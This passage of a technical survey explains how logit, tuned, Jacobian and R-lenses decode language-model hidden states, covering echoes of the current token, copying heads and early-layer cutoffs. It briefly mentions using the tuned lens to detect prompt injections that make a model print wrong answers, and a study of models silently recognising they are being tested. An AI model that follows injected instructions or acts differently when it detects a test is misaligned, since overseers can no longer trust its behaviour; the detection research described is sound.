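Concept heads tended to be in the early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. The two kinds also attended to different positions. When Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the strongest token heads attended to "window" and the strongest concept heads to "ane".

Switching off token heads and concept heads separately showed that each kind can work without the other. Without its strongest token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and find synonyms. When asked to copy a sentence, it paraphrased, for example by writing "many times" where the original had "in many cases". Removing the concept heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at literal copying. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effect of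 removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

Concept heads also carry meaning across languages. The researchers took these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

Later work supports the distinction. In the experiment by He and colleagues, when the other words in the prompt could not attend to the name, almost half the answers referred to the right person but did not use the exact name given, such as "George" for "Orwell". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models use the pronoun a text has assigned to a person. Removing a small set of concept-copying heads sharply reduced accuracy.

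In the logit lens, a copy of a word's meaning may appear as a synonym, a translation or another name for the same person, which a count of exact matches with the prompt would miss. But an inexact match is not necessarily a copy of another token. "Chords" at the position of "chord" in Gemma-2-2B is more likely a near echo of the current token.

### Tests that separate the two routes

The tests below distinguish an echo from a copy. In each test, v is the token the lens returns at position i, and j is the earlier position a copy would come from.

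| Test | Expected result for an echo | Expected result for a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the token at position j | The lens still returns v | The replacement appears instead, or v loses its lead |
| Block attention to position j | The lens still returns v | The score of v drops |
| Use a prompt in which no token repeats | The lens still returns the current token | The current token cannot come from an earlier occurrence |
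| Compare many contexts that end in the same token | The readout is the same in most contexts | The readout varies with the context |
| Split the score by source token | The embedding and position i supply most of the score of v | Position j supplies most of the score of v |

**Replacing the earlier token** is the simplest test because it requires only a second prompt. In "Water boils at sea level. Water", one could change "boils" to "freezes" and compare what the lens returns at the second "Water". If it returns "boils" before the change and "freezes" after it, the word came from the prompt. If it returns "boils" both times, the model probably supplied the word from general knowledge. If it returns "Water" both times, the result fits an echo, but the first "Water" is still a possible source and needs a separate test. The replacement should have the same number of tokens so that later words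 keep their positions. It may change the meaning of the text, so a small change in a score does not prove copying.

**Blocking attention** removes a connection inside the model without changing the text. He et al. set the chosen attention weight to zero after the softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to one, so the weights on all other positions stay the same at that step. Blocking the position before the softmax would spread its share over the others, which could change the readout for unrelated reasons.

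Even when attention from position i to position j is blocked, a copy of the token at j can still reach i through a third position. He et al. prevented the answer position from reading the name and found that the model almost always failed to produce it, so the words in between had rarely stored it. Adding a fitting description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" increased the number of correct answers, though most were still wrong. An incorrect description or the phrase "a human" made little difference. A strict test therefore blocks attention to position j from all later positions, not only from position i.

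If no token in the prompt repeats, the echo cannot have been copied from an earlier occurrence of the current token. Random tokens are particularly suitable because they give induction heads no earlier pattern to continue. However, they are unlike normal text, so the echo may last for a different number of layers. Ordinary sentences in which every word occurs once would be a useful second check.

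*The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares contexts that end in the same token to study how early a hidden state resembles its own final state more than those of other texts. One sample had 2,000 contexts per model, 40 for each of 50 frequent final tokens. This difference in resemblance was smaller among contexts with the same last token, so the current token accounts for part of the early similarity. The same comparison would suit the logit lens. If 40 different texts end in "of" and the lens returns "of" at layer 3 for all of them, their varied earlier tokens are unlikely to be the cause.

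That paper also removes the direction of the current token's embedding from the state. If ê is the embedding scaled to length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · ê) ê

Removing the current token's direction from the state helps show what else the state contains, but it cannot distinguish an echo from a copy of the same token. With tied weights and no learned gains, the current token then scores exactly zero, whatever raised its score before. Subtracting the original embedding is more informative. In the last row of the "sat cat" table, the state is (6.5, 1.5). Removing the direction of "cat" gives (0, 1.5), where "cat" scores 0. Subtracting its embedding (2, 0) gives (4.5, 1.5), where "cat" still leads with 9 against 6 for "mat". This shows that something besides the embedding raises the score of "cat", but not whether it comes from the current position or an earlier one.

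Splitting the score by source token can distinguish an echo from a copy. Ferrando and colleagues divide each attention layer's contribution to a score into one part for each position the layer reads from. An echo should show a large embedding term, possibly with a further contribution from position i, while a copy should show a large contribution from an earlier position.

The positions do not correspond exactly to input tokens, because the state at each position already mixes information from earlier ones. Ferrando and colleagues correct for this by estimating what share of each state comes from each input token. In their example, the states at two positions add 10 and 4 points to the score of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so its total contribution is

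10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6

The correction also matters for position i. Once a head has copied a word there, later heads that attend to position i may pass on that word along with the current token. Without the correction, both would count as support from the current position.

The shares are estimates that treat each state as a weighted average of the states in the layer below. The corrected scores agreed better with linguistic rules than the uncorrected ones when the relevant word was far away, such as a verb's distant subject. The method still does not divide the MLP terms among the source tokens. This is a problem for GPT-2 Small, where the first MLP re-encodes the current token, because the method lists that MLP's contribution separately even though it may belong to the echo.

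One could study the self-echo by applying the method to the difference in score between the current token and the highest-scoring other token at each layer. Ferrando and colleagues applied it to OPT-125M and BLOOM, but only to explain next-word predictions. There appears to be no published breakdown of the echo in either model, so we don't know how much of it comes from the embedding and how much from heads that attend to their own position.

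### When both routes lead to the same token

If the current token has already occurred in the text, the top token doesn't show where the readout came from. At the second "Water" in the example, the readout "Water" could come from the embedding at that position or from a head that reads the first "Water". *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) looks for "anti-induction" heads, which attend from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, whereas induction heads attend to the token after that occurrence. The paper associates anti-induction heads with retrieving the token to the left, but a head with the same attention pattern could also copy the token it attends to.

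Replacing the first "Water" with "Oil" would help show whether the decoding at the second "Water" comes from the echo or from copying. If "Water" keeps the same score there at that layer, the first "Water" contributed nothing. If the score falls but "Water" still ranks first, both the echo and copying may have contributed. Repeated tokens are common in ordinary text, since words such as "the" and "of" recur in almost every paragraph. An echo count could include only the first occurrence of each token, but it would then contain fewer function words. Function words may stop decoding to themselves at earlier layers than other words do, so the count might overstate how many layers the echo lasts.

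The other difficult case is a next token that repeats the current one, as in "By noon she had had enough". At the first "had", the readout "had" matches both the current token and the next. The model has processed only "By noon she had" and may well predict something else, such as "finished". Comparing the readout with the model's final prediction, not just with the text, would show whether it does. The top-5 test by Lys and colleagues would count such a readout as a match with both tokens.

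The comparison no longer helps when the model actually predicts the repetition. At the third position of "ha ha ha ha", "ha" is the current token, an earlier token and probably the next token. The lens could return "ha" at every layer even if the source of that decoding changed from the embedding to copying heads. Splitting the score for "ha" by source could still reveal the change, because the embedding's contribution stays fixed while the contribution from earlier positions grows. A count based only on top tokens is safer without such positions.

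## How the tuned lens replaces the current token with a next-token guess

The tuned lens applies a learned map to each hidden state before decoding it. Training fits this map so that the decoded output matches the model's final next-token prediction. That prediction is rarely the same as the current token, so the tuned lens usually returns a next-token guess instead of the current token. This makes early layers easier to read in models such as BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the logit lens often returns the input. However, some of these guesses come from the learned map rather than from the model's own computation.

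### The map and its training

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens by adding two corrections to the logit lens. A constant vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of what the later blocks would add. A matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the final layer. The result is

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) )

An affine map is a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant. Each layer has its own map, which applies to every token and position.

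The model's weights stay frozen, including the final normalisation and W_U. For the largest GPT-2, each matrix A_ℓ has 2.56 million entries, whereas a new unembedding for a single layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that learning new unembeddings also took considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity and b_ℓ as zero, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens. It then minimises the average of

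KL(p ‖ q_ℓ)

over many text positions, where p is the model's final output and q_ℓ is the readout at layer ℓ. Because the target is the model's output and not the word that actually follows, the lens has no incentive to predict the text better than the model does. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They could train the maps for all layers of a model in under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

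### Why training removes the echo

Raising the score of token u changes the loss at the rate q_ℓ(u) − p(u), so training lowers a token's score wherever the lens gives it more probability than the model does. Suppose the current token is "New" and the model gives "York" a 90% probability of coming next and "New" almost none, while the untrained lens gives "New" 98% and "York" 1%. The rates are then about 0.98 for "New" and −0.89 for "York", so training lowers the score of "New" and raises the score of "York".

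The loss favours the current token only where the model itself predicts a repeat, for example at the first "very" in "very very good". So if a well-trained tuned lens returns the current token, it is more likely to be predicting a repeat than copying the input.

The constant b_ℓ can hide an echo without using the state to predict anything. In the example vocabulary, cat = (2, 0), sat = (0, 2) and mat = (1, 1), with tied weights and no normalisation. If A is the identity and b = (−1, 3), the lens gives these scores at layer 0:

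| Current token | State after the map | Score of "cat" | Score of "sat" | Score of "mat" | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 3) | 2 | 6 | 4 | sat |
| sat | (−1, 5) | −2 | 10 | 4 | sat |
| mat | (0, 4) | 0 | 8 | 4 | sat |

The lens now returns "sat" everywhere, including at "cat" and "mat", where it previously returned the input token. To return each token's own likely successor, it usually needs a matrix A that treats the tokens differently.

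### The best possible readout at layer 0

At layer 0, the state contains only the current token and, in some models, its position. Without position vectors, every text that ends in "New" has the same state at "New", so the lens must return the same probabilities for all of them.

Suppose "New" occurs in only two equally common contexts. In a text about American cities, the model gives "York" a probability of 0.9 and "Zealand" 0.1. In a text about the Pacific, the probabilities are reversed. The table shows the average loss for three possible readouts.

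| Readout at "New" | York | Zealand | New | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 6.17 |
| Correct for American cities only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Average of both contexts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 |

The average is the best possible readout. If p_c is the model's output in context c and p̄ is the average of these outputs, then for any readout q

average of KL(p_c ‖ q) = average of KL(p_c ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

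The first term on the right does not depend on the lens. The second is zero only if q equals p̄. In the example, the ideal readout therefore gives "York" a probability of (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. If the American context were three times as common as the other, that probability would be 0.7.

The remaining 0.53 bits come from the missing context. Once an attention layer adds information from the earlier words, the two states at "New" can differ, and the lens can give "York" a high probability in one text and a low one in the other.

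Repeating this calculation for every token gives a table of likely next tokens, such as "York" and "Zealand" after "New" and perhaps "the" after "of". Because GPT-2 adds position vectors, its ideal table would have a separate entry for each token at each position.

A single affine map can only approximate such a table. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion entries even without positions, while the map for the largest version has about 2.6 million parameters. Lopardo and colleagues measure how compatible a layer is with the output by the divergence that remains after training, as in their comparison of the tied and untied OLMo-1B.

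At layer 0, no block has run yet. The embedding identifies the current token, "New", and the tuned lens's learned map supplies the next token, "York". A readout of "York" at this layer is therefore not evidence that the model has started to predict it.

From layer 1 on, the model itself may have partly replaced the current token with a next-token guess. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) studies small parts of language models that predict the next token from the current one alone. In the full models, the first layer sharply rotates the states, so that they line up with the output states instead of the input embeddings. A next-token guess at layer 1 could therefore come from the model, the lens or both. The tuned readout at layer 0 is a useful baseline, because any improvement at layer 1 must depend on what the first block did.

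### Early results on BLOOM, GPT-Neo and Pythia

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models that the logit lens decoded poorly. For BLOOM 560M, they compared the two lenses with and without passing the state through the model's last block before decoding. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity in both cases, so its learned map helps even when the last block does some of the conversion.

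For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits. The tuned lens had much less bias, meaning that its average readout was closer to the model's average output. It also gave interpretable predictions before layer 21 on an example text.

Low bias alone is weak evidence that a lens decodes individual states well. A lens that returned the model's average output at every position would have zero bias, even though its output would not depend on the text. Perplexity is a better test because it depends on the prediction at each position.

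Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens uses the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal changed the tuned readout most, then removed the same directions inside the model and measured the change in its output. The sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.89.

In a second test, on Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another text, then compared the resulting changes in the tuned lens's readout and the model's output. The two changes matched better in later layers than in earlier ones, so the evidence that the tuned lens reflects the model's own processing is weakest in the early layers, where a decoding would repeat the current input token.

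More recently, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for GPT-2 Small in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. They also found early layers the hardest to decode, with readouts at the earliest layer remaining furthest from the final output even with a full matrix A_ℓ. We would expect this if the state there contains little context.

### Why common words dominate early readouts

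*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (October 2025) used the tuned lens to examine what kind of token ranks first at each layer. The researchers cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and decoded the last position in Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and the largest GPT-2 model. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens for more than 75% of the passages, compared with about 33% in the model's final predictions.

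Almost 80% of these early top choices changed by the final layer. The researchers conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and later refine them. With little context, a common word such as "the" is the guess most likely to be right.

The same pattern could come from the lens. If a state contained nothing that an affine map could use, the best readout would be the average final output, which would put the same common token first at every position. A successor table would also often put common words first, because "the" often follows "of" and a comma often follows a noun. In both cases, the common words would come from what the map had learned about the model's outputs, even if the model had not yet computed a next-token prediction.

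The study includes two checks on whether the lens causes the result. The first compared each token's average probability in the tuned readouts with its average in the model's final output. The averages were similar even in early layers, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. The researchers conclude that the tuned lens does not inflate the probabilities of common tokens.

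This check rules out inflated averages, but it doesn't show that the common tokens come from the states. A lens that returned the average final output everywhere would pass perfectly. If "the" had an average probability of 5% and every other token had less, such a lens would rank "the" first at every position without overstating its average probability. Training also pushes the average readout towards the average output, which partly explains the match.

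In the second check, the researchers trained a new lens with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss. "The" was still the second most common top choice in the early layers. This is stronger evidence, because a preference due only to the frequency of "the" in training should have shrunk. But the researchers reduced the weight of only this token, and a lens that raises the scores of other common words may also raise the score of "the" if their rows in W_U are similar.

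The researchers add that they trained the maps for all layers with the same loss, yet common words dominate only in the early ones. The same pattern would appear if the lens defaulted to common words wherever it could extract little from the state. Decoding the average state at each layer would test this more directly. If the average state's readout closely resembled those of individual states, the common words would be coming mainly from the lens.

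*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports evidence for this explanation in another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing the constant b_ℓ made the tuned lens's readouts almost the same as those of the logit lens. The paper concludes that the tuned lens's advantage in these layers comes entirely from the constant, "which means it is ignoring the input". If so, the lens doesn't even provide a successor table there, since that would require different guesses after different tokens.

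The results for GPT-2 Small suggest that the matrix matters in the early layers of some models. To save memory, Pettyjohn and colleagues replaced the full matrix with the identity plus a low-rank correction, which can change the state in only a limited number of directions. If the constant alone produced the change in the readout, this restriction should hardly affect it. Yet with a rank-64 correction, the restricted lens gave the same top token as the full one at only 56.7% of positions in the earliest layer, compared with 88.8% in the last.

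Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between training runs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even a correction with as many parameters as the full matrix gave the same top token only 79% of the time on average.

### The objection that the tuned lens skips ahead

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* criticises the tuned lens as a tool for inspecting intermediate steps because it tends to "skip ahead" to the output. One prompt asks about the colour of a planet without naming it, so the model first has to identify Mars. The Jacobian lens returns "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens returns "red" from 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers.

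The training objective explains this tendency. At any layer, the ideal readout is the average of the model's final outputs over all the texts that produce the same state. The lens therefore lowers its loss by using any sign of "Mars" to predict "red". Returning "Mars" would raise the loss, even if the state clearly represents Mars, because "Mars" is not the next token.

The lens may not need to detect Mars to return "red". The researchers suggest that it predicts what kind of word the answer will be and then returns the most likely word of that kind, which could be "red" for a question about colour. A question about a planet of a different colour would test this. If the lens still returned "red" at the same layers, the early readout would not show that the model had computed the answer.

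In principle, a decoder of unlimited power could return the model's final prediction from an early state. According to the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, different prompts almost certainly lead to different states at the last position, so such a decoder could reconstruct the prompt and run the whole model on it. The tuned lens cannot do this because it has only one affine map per layer. The depth at which it first returns the final prediction depends on both what that map can extract and how far the model's computation has progressed.

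A larger comparison used six sets of prompts, each prompt with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The tuned lens recovered these concepts less well than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens. In two of the sets it recovered almost none, but there the researchers decoded the state at a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the topic, so a lens trained to predict that token was bound to do badly.

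The tuned lens was trained to match the model's final output, and its readouts were closer to that output than those of the other two lenses at every depth. Pettyjohn and colleagues consider the approaches complementary because a trained lens estimates the eventual output, while the Jacobian lens estimates what a state represents locally.

The choice of lens therefore depends on what researchers want to measure. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". They chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each layer's state was to one from which the answer could be read directly, not what it would become after further processing. A tuned lens might have returned a common family word as soon as the state indicated that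 some family word should come next.

### When the tuned lens is the better choice

The tuned lens is better for finding out what a model is likely to predict. Belrose and colleagues used it to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make a model misbehave. They ran Pythia 12B on nine tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a wrong answer, and recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer. They then used two standard outlier-detection methods to look for unusual patterns in these changes.

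On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the two detectors scored 0.99 and 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.89 and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. However, a simpler method that used only the middle layer's states did at least as well on nearly every task, so detecting injections doesn't require a tuned lens.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compared the layer at which the model's top answer stops changing with the point in training when the model settled on that answer. Questions that took longer to learn tended to need more layers. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of eleven tasks.

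*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tests, without relying on the lens alone, the finding that valid answer letters reach the top ranks before the model chooses between them. The researchers took a state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after early insertions, but answered "positive" or "negative" after later ones. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the depth the lens had indicated. The exception was Llama-3-8B, partly because the lens ranked "neutral" highly although it wasn't one of the options.

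### What the tuned lens hides

The tuned lens can make different current tokens look the same. These invented readouts at layer 0 illustrate the problem:

| Text so far | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Model's final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop closes early on Monday | Monday | , | . |
| The shop closes early on Tuesday | Tuesday | , | . |
| She drank a glass of | of | the | water |

A user can no longer tell from the top token of the tuned readout whether the first text ends in "Monday" or "Tuesday". The states still differ, and the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens may differ too.

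Because the tuned lens can show next-token guesses from the start in both BLOOM and GPT-2, it also hides the layer at which the current token stops scoring highest against the rows of W_U, and how much later this happens in BLOOM. Where the logit lens returns the current token, only the tuned lens is mainly estimating the next token, although Barez and colleagues describe both lenses that way.

Decoding the same state with both lenses shows whether the model's output layer can already decode the next-token prediction without the tuned lens's learned map. If the logit lens returns "New" while the tuned lens returns "York", the state still points mainly towards "New" in the model's output coordinates, but the learned map can use it to predict "York". If both return "York", the output layer can already decode that prediction without the map.

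## What is gained and lost by skipping the early layers

Many researchers skip the early layers because their readouts are unreliable. Unlike the tuned lens, this needs no training, and it removes most decodings that return the input token if the cutoff is late enough for the model. However, the skipped layers may contain information that another method could decode.

### Cutoffs in use and the reasons for them

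Skipping the early layers dates back to *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens. Its main plots omit the input row because, nostalgebraist explains, it looks so different from the others that it is distracting. In GPT-2, the decodings return the input token almost exclusively in that row, so a reader who saw only these plots could not tell that this happens at layer 0. The KL plots later in the post include the row.

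DoLa, a method for generating more factual text, has a more practical reason to avoid layer 0. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, compare the final layer's next-token probabilities with those of an earlier layer and favour the tokens that gained most in between:

1. Decode several candidate layers with the model's output matrix.
2. Choose the candidate whose probabilities differ most from the final ones.
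3. Keep only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, and score each one by log( q_final / q_early ).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference in step 2. It averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no token in common.

In the paper's illustration, the model must name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the higher layers. The last input token is "is". The numbers below are invented.

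| Next token | Final layer | Early guess | Echo of "is" | Score against the guess | Score against the echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Olympia | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 2.1 | 8.3 |

Comparing the final layer with the early guess puts "Olympia" first, but comparing it with the echo leaves "Seattle" first because the echo gives both cities the same tiny probability. Step 2 would still choose the echo because it diverges more from the final layer. If the echo gives "is" a probability of 98% and we group all other tokens together, its divergence is about 0.96 bits, compared with 0.20 for the early guess. A layer that returns the current token would therefore usually be selected, even though comparing the final layer with it doesn't help.

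Chuang and colleagues kept layer 0 among the candidates for the original LLaMA models, which have separate input and output matrices. The implementation in Hugging Face's Transformers library starts the candidates at layer 2 if a model ties these matrices and has more than two blocks, because decoding the embedding would just return the input token. This removes only layer 0, since odd-numbered layers are never candidates.

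Excluding layer 0 works for GPT-2, whose echo ends after one block, but not for models with a longer echo. If a user selects the lower half of Gemma-2-2B, the candidates are layers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and most positions still return their own token at layers 2, 4 and 6. For OPT-125M, the only candidates are layers 2 and 4, where the echo is probably still strong. Selecting the upper half avoids most of the problem. Chuang and colleagues found that upper layers worked best on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, for all four LLaMA sizes. The code does not exclude layer 0 if a user lists it by hand.

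Recent papers tend to skip early layers because the readouts there are generally unreliable, not because of the echo. *The Latin Substrate* (May 2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, restricts its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers, where example readouts show fragments of words in Latin letters. Those layers are a sensible choice for describing the fragments, but the analysis cannot show when they first arise, because the researchers chose the layers by looking for the fragments.

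*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) tests whether the Jacobian lens can detect that a model recognises a test without saying so. It averages the scores over layers 24 to 58 of 63. This range comes from earlier work on Claude models and was fixed independently of the paper's own labels, which avoids choosing layers by their results. The choice assumes that the same relative depths matter in a different model.

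An early readout can also be unreliable without echoing the input token. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, most of the logit lens's top tokens at early layers were outside the 1,000 most common ones. The researchers attribute this to the lens failing to decode the states, since a failed decoding would usually give a token from outside the top 1,000, where most of the vocabulary is. Echoes would have included about as many common words as the passages contain, so this pattern looks more like noise. Skipping the early layers may be reasonable in both cases, but only echoes look meaningful enough to mislead.

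### How the Jacobian lens decodes a state

The best-documented early cutoff comes from work with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry gives how much one coordinate of the final state changes for a small change in one coordinate of an earlier state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

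J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

The average runs over positions t, over t and all later positions t′, and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context and keeps what a state generally disposes the model to say, either now or later. The readout is

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

When J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. With the vocabulary cat = (2, 0), sat = (0, 2) and mat = (1, 1), the logit lens decodes the state (2, 0) to "cat". If the remaining blocks, on average, halve the first coordinate and add its original value to the second, then J_ℓ turns (2, 0) into (1, 2), which decodes to "sat", with a score of 4 against 2 for "cat".

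The Jacobian lens contains the logit lens as one of its parts. The final state at position t equals the present state plus later additions, so its Jacobian is

∂h_(final, t) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) = I + the effect through later blocks

The identity matrix I represents the part of the state that passes through unchanged. The other part, the effect through later blocks, is small near the end of the network, so the two lenses agree there. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses assign nearly perpendicular directions to the same token, so the effect through later blocks must dominate.

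*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses fitted at 24 training checkpoints, shows how much the unchanged part can distort a comparison. On fixed random directions, the lens of an untrained model with random weights had a cosine of 0.51 with the lens of the fully trained model. Subtracting the unchanged part reduced the cosine to 0.008.

### Skipping positions instead of layers

In descriptions of the Jacobian lens, skipping the beginning can also mean leaving out the first tokens of each text rather than the first layers of the network. For the Olmo lenses, the average excludes the first four positions and the last one. The finished lens can still decode any position at every layer for which it has a matrix.

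The last position has no next token to predict and no later positions to affect, so its Jacobian covers only its own final state. Including it would pull the average towards the identity, and so towards the logit lens. The first few positions have little or no context, which may make their states unusual. Gurnee and colleagues tried excluding these positions for Sonnet 4.5 but found no meaningful improvement.

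*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes filtering pairs of positions instead. For each text, one can arrange the Jacobians in a grid, with the position of the changed state on one axis and the affected position on the other. The paper proposes keeping only the pairs with the largest Jacobians. It also proposes setting the diagonal to zero, which leaves out each state's effect on its own position.

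The identity term occurs only on the diagonal, where the source and target positions are the same, because a state can reach later positions only through attention. Removing the diagonal therefore removes the logit-lens part of the Jacobian lens at every layer. The lens might still return the current token where the model is likely to use that word again later.

Layer numbers need to be checked as carefully as positions. When the Olmo lenses were being prepared, the state was mistakenly measured before a block instead of after it. The resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published lens for the intended layer, so the mistake looked like ordinary noise, but it shifts every reported cutoff by one layer.

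### The layer bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. Layer numbers are percentages of depth, so "layer 38" is 38% of the way through the network. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points apart, which limits how precisely they can place the boundaries between bands.

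Before about layer 38, the Jacobian lens returns little that is interpretable. From there to about layer 92, it returns concepts related to what the model is working out, such as "Mars" in a question about a planet's colour. After that, it mostly returns the next token. Four measures change at around the same depths:

| Measure of the Jacobian lens | Before about 38 | About 38 to 92 | After about 92 |
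|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top token matches the model's next-token prediction | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How far a few tokens stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same top token recurs at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the state's dimensions that the lens's token directions occupy | Small | Large | Rises again slightly |

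The researchers also measured how similarly the lens arranged the vocabulary at each pair of layers. Layers were more similar to others in their own band than to those in other bands. The researchers caution that sampling only some layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the change is more gradual in some models.

The second measure, excess kurtosis, helps distinguish an echo of the current token from noise. The first and third measures would be low in both cases, since an echo would rarely match the next-token prediction and its top token would change from position to position. But in an echo, the current token would stand out strongly from the rest of the vocabulary. Excess kurtosis near zero therefore suggests that the early Jacobian-lens readouts are mostly noise. None of the four measures tests the logit lens.

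Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the empty early band. The Jacobian lens may break down so far from the output and miss content that is there. Or the early states may contain no content that the model could put into words, that a linear method could read and that also affects the output.

To find out whether the boundary at layer 38 means anything to the model itself, they gave it ambiguous inputs. In the sentences with country names described earlier, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

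(1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

In the early layers, as α went from 0 to 1, the state at that position moved smoothly between the states for the two pure inputs. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's state and then switched sharply to the other's. This measurement does not use the lens, so the boundary is not just an artefact of the decoding.

The early states do contain information, since their smooth response to α means that they track the input token. Layer 38 therefore seems to be where one interpretation of the input becomes fixed, not where information first becomes available. Starting the analysis there makes sense for studying that interpretation, but not for studying how it forms.

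### The R-lens and the case for keeping early layers

The R-lens, the 2026 variant of the Jacobian lens mentioned earlier, produces interpretable readouts in some of the layers that the band leaves out. To limit the build-up of errors, it changes three steps in the calculation that works backwards from the final layer, but leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

- Normalisation divides a state by a measure of its size. The R-lens treats that divisor as constant, whereas an ordinary Jacobian also includes the effect of the state on the divisor.
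- The activation function in many MLPs multiplies each number z by a factor that depends on z. The R-lens treats this factor as constant too.
- Many MLPs multiply the outputs of two branches. If the branches give 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each value by its slope and adding the results gives 3 · 2 + 2 · 3 = 12. The R-lens halves each contribution, which gives 6 again.

After each modification, multiplying a step's slope by its input reproduces that step's output. This suits a lens because a lens multiplies its matrix by a whole state, and an ordinary slope is accurate only for small changes in its input.

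Besides near echoes, the early R-lens readouts include some words that appear much later or never with the Jacobian lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at "sushi" by layer 2 with the R-lens but only at layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, but the Jacobian lens never returns it at that position. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000th.

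The developers compared the lenses on five kinds of prompt, including two-step factual questions, misspellings and the first lines of rhyming couplets. Each prompt had a known concept that the model should represent without stating it, and they checked whether that concept was among the top ten tokens at each layer. The R-lens did better on most models. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. It had no advantage on the smallest model with ordinary MLPs or the smallest model with MLPs divided into "experts", only some of which are active for each token.

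They also tested whether the directions affect the models' accuracy. On 30 two-step questions, they removed the direction for the unstated concept, such as "Japan", from the hidden state at the second-to-last position. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when they removed the direction only in the first half of the layers.

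The developers conclude that early states do contain content that the model could output as words, which contradicts the second explanation for the empty band. The removal experiment is good evidence for this in the larger models. However, the first half of a network includes many layers after layer 2, so the experiment doesn't show that a model has already inferred "Japan" by that point. The lens averages over what later layers do with a state, and those layers may turn "sushi" into "Japan". Applying the R-lens to layer 0 would help test this. If it returned "Japan" from the embedding, before any block had run, the association would have to come from the lens.

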